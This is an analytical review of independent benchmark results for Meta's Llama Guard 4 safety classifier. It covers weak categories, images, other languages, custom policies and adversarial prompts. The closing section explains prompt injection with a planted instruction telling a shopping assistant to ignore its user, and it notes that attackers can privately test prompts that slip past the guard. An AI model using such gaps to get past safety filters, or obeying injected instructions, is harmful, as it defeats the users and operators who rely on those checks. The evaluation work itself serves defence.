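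Meta's argument is weaker for comparisons between Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, because they share a policy and a test with a different one should penalize both. In its prompt documentation, Meta gives Llama Guard 4 the list of categories on which it trained Llama Guard 3. Rival developers have an interest in showing that their models beat Llama Guard, but no obvious reason to favour the older version. Their comparisons of the two versions are therefore more reliable than their rankings of their own models against Llama Guard.

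### The Domyn benchmark

Llama Guard 4's worst overall result comes from Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a workshop paper from the AI company Domyn. They tested 14 guard models, none of them Domyn's, on 79,331 English samples, of which 43,393 were unsafe. Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3% of the unsafe samples, ranking 12th by recall, with a precision of 78.5% and an F1 of 46.8%.

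Ranking by recall favours models that flag a lot. Qwen3Guard's 4B model came first with 84.0%, but its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 46% of the safe samples, compared with 11% for Llama Guard 4. The researchers also counted its "controversial" label as unsafe, and counting it as safe would have moved the model to tenth. Llama Guard 4 came only tenth even on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed unsafe samples and wrongly flagged safe ones.

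Llama Guard 4's recall varied widely by category. The table compares it with the average of all 14 models.

| Benchmark category | Llama Guard 4 recall, % | Average recall, % | Closest category in Meta's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 81.5 | 78 | S11, suicide and self-harm |
| Violence | 80.7 | 71 | S1, violent crimes |
| Health misinformation | 57.4 | 57 | S6, specialized advice |
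| Hate speech | 32.8 | 62 | S10, hate |
| Sexual content | 29.7 | 59 | S12, sexual content |
| Threats | 20.5 | 43 | S2, non-violent crimes |
| Harassment | 18.6 | 54 | None for general harassment |
| Profanity | 12.1 | 51 | None |

### Keyword matching or policy mismatch

Harsh and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard 4 relies on keywords rather than meaning. They report that it missed 18.9% of unsafe samples in "explicit" categories and 83.0% in "implicit" ones. The first figure is the average for violence and suicide, and the second matches the average for harassment, threats and profanity.

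Profanity is an odd choice for the implicit group, since swear words are among the most explicit forms of harmful language. A model that matched keywords should do well on it. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier in the same test, had 92% recall on profanity and 19% on violence. Llama Guard 4 had higher recall on violence than on profanity.

A policy mismatch better explains the low scores on profanity and general harassment. Under Meta's policy, an insult full of swear words should be classified as safe unless it also falls into a category such as hate. The researchers made the mismatch worse by removing samples that didn't fit their own definition of safety. These samples were about cybercrime, illegal goods, weapons, financial crime and privacy, all of which Meta's taxonomy covers.

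Llama Guard 4's recall also varied with the source of the samples. About 73% of the unsafe samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web. The researchers labelled a fragment unsafe if an automated tool gave it a toxicity score above 0.5. Recall was 22.0% on these fragments, but 63.1% on BeaverTails, 92.2% on HarmBench and 92.9% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

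Raising the toxicity threshold to 0.7 increased Llama Guard 4's overall recall from 33.3% to 50.0%, but mostly because fewer web fragments then counted as unsafe. The published totals imply that recall was still only about 29% on the web fragments that remained, which were the ones with the highest toxicity scores.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. The toxicity score averages a fragment with the text that followed it, but the researchers tested only prompts, so a label could depend on words that the guard models never received. Policy mismatch can't easily explain the low detection rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which Groq recommends as a replacement for Llama Guard 4. It had a policy written for the benchmark's categories but caught only 24.9% of unsafe samples and 8.6% of those labelled profanity.

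Meta's taxonomy covers hate, sexual content and threats, yet Llama Guard 4's recall on them was about half the average. The low score on sexual content may partly reflect a difference in definitions, since S12 covers erotica and a crude remark may not qualify. That explanation is less convincing for hate and threats.

Llama Guard 4 also missed 8 of the 103 HarmBench requests and 11 of the 154 from StrongREJECT, while five other models caught every StrongREJECT request. On the human-labelled BeaverTails samples, the best models caught about 94%, 31 points more than Llama Guard 4. However, all the BeaverTails samples in the benchmark are unsafe, so this comparison does not penalize models for flagging safe content.

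A separate test supports the concern about hate. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) compared Llama Guard 4 with a guard model from their company, FutureAGI. They first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro review the labels of public datasets, and checked samples of its changes themselves. They changed 21% of the text labels, almost always from violation to no violation, which suggests that false violation labels are common in such data.

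Even with the revised labels, Llama Guard 4's F1 was only 37.6 on toxicity, 44.3 on sexism and 55.0 on privacy. The toxicity score may again reflect mismatch, but the sexism score is harder to explain that way, since S10 covers content that demeans people because of their sex. The published figures imply that Llama Guard 4 caught about 30% of the sexist messages and wrongly flagged 4% of the non-sexist ones. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.0 on the same messages.

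Harsh and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 with its standard categories. A second run with added categories for profanity and harassment would show how much of the shortfall comes from the policy.

### The Artificial Analysis test

In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran both Llama Guards in their standard formats, with the models' own categories. For models that need a policy from the user, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, it wrote a broad one that included harassment and threats. Those models therefore had instructions closer to the test labels than Llama Guard did.

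The test uses 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. Like the Domyn benchmark, it scores only prompts, so it doesn't measure output filtering. The ToxicChat prompts come from real users of a public chatbot, and only about 7% are toxic, which lowers F1 on that set. The overall score weights the three sets equally.

Artificial Analysis presents its scores in interactive charts instead of a table. Averaging the Qwen team's prompt scores for ToxicChat and WildGuardTest with Lek and colleagues' scores for XSTest gives about 69 for Llama Guard 4 and 73 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Artificial Analysis' own figures may differ from these estimates.

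Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guard models in the comparison, but says it did the analysis independently. It recommends that future benchmarks test whether guard models can follow a policy supplied at runtime.

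## Independent tests on images, other languages and adversarial inputs

Llama Guard 4 scores poorly on most outside tests of images, although many of those tests fall outside the limits Meta sets on its use. It also does worse than Llama Guard 3 8B in languages other than English. It recognizes most plainly harmful requests but misses many disguised ones.

### Images with and without text

The most detailed image results come from *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a guard model for text, images, video and audio. The table gives F1 scores on prompts as percentages. SafeQwen2.5-VL, a model from the Korean research institute ETRI, also classifies unsafe images.

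| Test set | Input | Items | Llama Guard 4 | SafeQwen2.5-VL 7B | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVAGuard | Image alone | 570 | 3.9 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| UnsafeBench | Image alone | 2,037 | 18.3 | 55.7 | 81.8 |
| VLGuard | Image alone | 1,000 | 40.7 | 74.2 | 77.9 |
| HoliSafe | Text with image | 4,031 | 36.5 | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| SPA-VL | Text with image | 7,000 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 99.6 |

Llama Guard 4 averaged 22 on images alone and 44 on text with images, weighted by the number of items. It scored 42.7 on a test of output filtering that used 14,000 responses from SPA-VL, while the best model scored 70.6.

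GuardReasoner-Omni and GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier model by some of the same researchers, have all the best scores. GuardReasoner-Omni was trained on data from every source in the table except HoliSafe. This probably explains the near-perfect score on SPA-VL. The makers of SafeQwen2.5-VL also created HoliSafe, so their model has an advantage on it too.

Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose Alibaba model rather than a guard model, is a more neutral comparison. It beat Llama Guard 4 on all five sets, with a weighted average of 47.4 against 38.8. But it scored only 7.6 on LLaVAGuard and 23.3 on UnsafeBench, two of the image-only sets. The researchers had prompted it to judge whether the user's request was harmful, and a picture without words contains no request. Llama Guard 4's template is also written for judging a user's message, so the same problem may have lowered its scores.

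### The Shieldstral comparison

The French AI company Mistral AI released its own guard model, Shieldstral, on 4 August 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Shieldstral*. The model has 3 billion parameters and answers a yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether it promotes violence.

The model card, Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, includes Llama Guard 4 in its image comparison. Llama Guard 4 had the lowest F1 of six models on all three test sets:

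| Test set | Llama Guard 4 | Nemotron-3.5-Safety 4B | Shieldstral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 59.9 | 84.2 | 97.7 |
| UnsafeBench | 30.8 | 67.7 | 81.8 |
| LLaVAGuard | 21.9 | 70.0 | 72.0 |

Llama Guard 4 scores 12 to 20 points higher here than in Zhu and colleagues' test. Both teams used the same number of UnsafeBench images, so the difference on that benchmark may come from how each team presented a lone image to the model.

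*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) attributes the low scores to Llama Guard 4's focus on conversations, which makes it less effective on images alone. The report gives the same explanation for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Safety, but that model scored 24 to 48 points higher than Llama Guard 4, so a focus on conversations can't explain the whole shortfall.

Another result on VLGuard suggests that Llama Guard 4's main problem is missing unsafe images, not raising false alarms. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on VLGuard (test)*, a page on the benchmark-collection site Wizwand, lists a recall of 48.1%, a precision of 99.6% and an accuracy of 66.56% for the model. These figures fit a test in which it flagged 481 of 1,000 unsafe items and 2 of 558 safe ones. Zhu and colleagues used a smaller version of the test, with 1,000 items in total.

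### Which tests respect Meta's limits

Zhu and colleagues' test includes three image-only sets, despite Meta's rule that images should come with text. UnsafeBench also mixes real photographs with AI-generated pictures, which Meta's rules exclude. The low scores still show developers that Llama Guard 4 is a poor choice for screening a gallery of uploaded photos.

HoliSafe and SPA-VL are fairer tests because they pair images with text. The SPA-VL response test is the most comparable to Meta's own single-image test, which also measured output filtering. The F1 scores are similar, at 43% on SPA-VL responses and 38% on Meta's test. Policy mismatch may explain some of the errors on SPA-VL, but it is less likely to explain Meta's result because Meta wrote the policy.

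None of these tests gave Llama Guard 4 several images at once, although handling them together is its main new ability. In the closest test, Zhu and colleagues took 16 frames from each video, had the model judge each frame separately, and counted the video as harmful if the model flagged any frame. Llama Guard 4's weighted average F1 was 19 on three video-only datasets and 63 on two datasets that paired videos with text.

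Judging frames one by one loses the order of events. The researchers could have put several frames into one prompt, although 16 images would be far more than the three or so Meta typically tested. Because they judged each frame separately, no one outside Meta has yet checked its reported F1 of 52% on multiple images.

### Llama Guard 4 as a filter for an image chatbot

Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, used Llama Guard 4 to screen inputs to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images. They gave Llama Guard 4 the question and image together, then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful inputs that still produced a harmful reply.

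The researchers compared Llama Guard 4 with their own method, FlowGuard, which flags an input when the chatbot's predictions from the text alone, the image alone and both together relate to each other in an unusual way. The table gives average success rates on MM-SafetyBench as percentages.

| Input | No defence | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 38 | 6 | 3 |
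| Attacks through text | 55 | 7 | 12 |
| Attacks through images | 64 | 8 | 7 |
| Attacks through both | 93 | 14 | 9 |

Llama Guard 4 defended better than FlowGuard against text attacks but worse against attacks that combined text and images. It did worse on VLSU, a dataset in which the harm can arise from the combination of text and image. On that dataset, 20% of image attacks and 24% of combined attacks succeeded against Llama Guard 4, compared with 7% and 9% against FlowGuard.

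These results look much better than the F1 scores on images, partly because an attack also counts as failed when the filter misses a harmful prompt but the chatbot refuses it or gives a harmless answer. Even without a filter, 62% of the plain harmful requests failed. Many of the pictures in MM-SafetyBench come from an image generator, so this test, too, falls partly outside Meta's limits.

The researchers give a false positive rate of 2.4% for FlowGuard but none for Llama Guard 4. They report how much each filter reduced the chatbot's accuracy on harmless questions. With Llama Guard 4, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 78.9% on ordinary questions about photos, and from 56.2% to 55.1% on questions about photos taken by blind people, which are often blurred or badly framed. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless questions that sound sensitive, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.8%.

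If the filter was equally likely to block questions that the chatbot would have answered correctly and incorrectly, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 1% on ordinary questions, 2% on questions about blind people's photos and 9% on MOSSBench. A service that receives mostly everyday questions would therefore see far fewer false alarms than a test of borderline questions suggests.

Excluding the time the chatbot needed to reply, Llama Guard 4 took 2.3 seconds per input and FlowGuard took 1.3 seconds. Llama Guard 4's average F1 was 0.88, and FlowGuard's was 0.94.

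### Results in other languages

Besides English, Meta supports seven languages for text: French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The broadest outside comparison is in *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba paper that presents a new guard model. It uses two multilingual test sets, PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and RTP-LX, which covers toxic language in 28. PolyGuard is unrelated to POLY-GUARD, the policy-based test by Kang and colleagues.

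The table gives average F1. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe.

| Model | PolyGuard: prompts / responses | RTP-LX: prompts / responses | Average: prompts / responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.4 / 54.7 | 44.3 / 63.3 | 53.3 / 59.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.5 / 66.3 | 46.1 / 75.2 | 57.3 / 70.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 83.1 / 74.7 | 75.5 / 79.9 | 79.3 / 77.3 |
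| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, loose | 80.3 / 74.7 | 41.7 / 82.6 | 61.0 / 78.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 85.8 / 79.2 | 82.1 / 88.4 | 83.9 / 83.8 |

Qwen3Guard 0.6B has a twentieth of Llama Guard 4's parameters but beats it by 26 points on prompts in strict mode. Much of that gap depends on policy. On RTP-LX prompts, switching from strict to loose mode lowers the small model's score by 34 points, to slightly below Llama Guard 4's. Llama Guard 4 scored only 43.0 on the English RTP-LX prompts, slightly less than its average over all languages, so its low score on RTP-LX is not mainly due to the other languages.

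On PolyGuard prompts, Llama Guard 4 scores at least 18 points below Qwen3Guard in either of Qwen3Guard's modes. The choice of mode changes Qwen3Guard's score by only three points, so these prompts are better evidence that Llama Guard 4 is weak in other languages.

Lin and colleagues also report PolyGuard scores for individual languages. Both Llama Guards support only the first four languages in this table.

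| Language | Prompts: Llama Guard 3 8B / 4 | Responses: Llama Guard 3 8B / 4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 76.8 / 74.4 | 70.3 / 66.0 |
| Spanish | 70.9 / 65.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 |
| French | 70.9 / 63.3 | 67.4 / 58.4 |
| Italian | 68.5 / 61.8 | 67.0 / 56.1 |
| Russian | 69.3 / 64.4 | 69.5 / 56.4 |
| Korean | 66.4 / 63.0 | 65.2 / 51.9 |
| Chinese | 67.9 / 62.5 | 63.7 / 54.8 |
| Japanese | 64.0 / 59.9 | 65.9 / 52.3 |
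| Arabic | 64.1 / 58.2 | 63.7 / 46.7 |

Llama Guard 4 scores only slightly better in languages it officially supports than in those it doesn't. On prompts, it averages 64 in Spanish, French and Italian and 62 in the five unsupported languages. The drop from English to any other language is larger, at 8.5 points or more. On responses, the gap between supported and unsupported languages is about four points. Separate scores are not available for the other four supported languages, German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, so they remain unchecked.

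Llama Guard 4 scored below its predecessor in every language tested. Its scores on responses fell more in other languages than in English, dropping 17 points in Arabic and 11.5 in Spanish, compared with 4.3 in English. Meta's own test of seven languages had found no change in F1.

Calvi and colleagues' results support Lin and colleagues' scores for Llama Guard 4. Calvi and colleagues combined PolyGuard and RTP-LX into one score per language. The average of Lin and colleagues' two scores is within about two points of that score for every language both teams list, except for Chinese prompts, where the difference is four points.

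In Calvi and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4's performance dropped much less than WildGuard's between English and Arabic. Its F1 on prompts fell from 56.9 to 51.5, while WildGuard's fell from 91.4 to 33.5. A guard model's high score in English therefore does not reliably predict its performance in another language.

### Custom categories

The Shieldstral report also has evidence on whether Llama Guard 4 can apply categories other than Meta's. Calvi and colleagues had LLMs write harmful texts for 52 narrow categories, which they grouped under 26 broader ones and 12 broader still. A guard model had to decide whether a text belonged to a given category. Texts that did not were usually harmful in a related way, so a model could not succeed by flagging everything harmful. For example, a text about kidnapping should not count as physical violence.

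Llama Guard 4's results were erratic, even between related categories. Its F1 was 90.3 on hacking but 4.0 on cybercrime, the broad category that includes hacking. It scored 97.8 on the promotion of suicide, the best of ten models, but 6.6 on the broader category of self-harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 98.0 on cybercrime and 92.7 on self-harm.

Calvi and colleagues classify Llama Guard 4 as a model whose policy is not meant to change, although Meta invites developers to edit the policy. Different wording of the categories might have helped, but a developer who adds a category should still test it on real examples before relying on it.

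### Adversarial inputs and Prompt Guard 2

Meta also warns that prompt injection may bypass Llama Guard 4. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an AI model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Meta offers a separate detector for these attacks, Llama Prompt Guard 2, in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters.

Llama Guard 4 checks whether a message falls under one of 14 listed hazards, while Prompt Guard 2 checks whether a text on any subject tries to override a model's instructions. A direct request for bomb-making instructions is meant to be caught by Llama Guard 4, since it doesn't try to override anything. If a web page tells a shopping assistant to ignore its user and recommend a certain brand, Prompt Guard 2 is the relevant model because none of the 14 hazards covers this. Some jailbreaks should trigger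 both.

Prompt Guard 2 reads only text, so it does not protect against instructions inside a picture. None of the outside tests described here uses it together with Llama Guard 4, as Meta intends developers to do.

Lin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 on its own on three sets of adversarial or harmful prompts. Its average F1 was 72.4, compared with 77.3 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 92.0 for Qwen3Guard 0.6B in strict mode. Llama Guard 4 scored 95.3 on StrongREJECT, where all the models did well, but only 61.4 on BreakShell and 60.6 on SEval-Attack. If those two sets contain only harmful prompts, those scores mean the model caught about 44% of them.

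YuFeng-XGuard's average of 97.6 is not a fair benchmark for other models, because BreakShell comes from an Alibaba competition and YuFeng-XGuard's training data includes material from SEval. But a guard model from PolyGuard's creators, who are outside the Alibaba team, averaged 94.2.

Lin and colleagues also tested the classifiers on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, where wrongly flagging many prompts lowers F1. Llama Guard 4 scored 34.0, while PolyGuard scored 10.3 and Qwen3Guard 0.6B in strict mode scored 8.2. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard therefore probably owe part of their advantage on attacks to flagging more prompts of every kind. Llama Guard 3 8B beat Llama Guard 4 on both the attacks and the harmless prompts, scoring 36.7 on the latter, so flagging less readily does not explain why Llama Guard 4 catches fewer attacks than the older model.

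These tests probably overestimate how well Llama Guard 4 would resist a determined attacker. Lin and colleagues used fixed collections of prompts. Yeon and colleagues used attacks aimed at the chatbot rather than the guard model. They tested FlowGuard, but not Llama Guard 4, against an attacker who knew how the guard worked. Anyone can download Llama Guard 4 and test prompts on it privately, so some attackers will probably use prompts they already know will pass.
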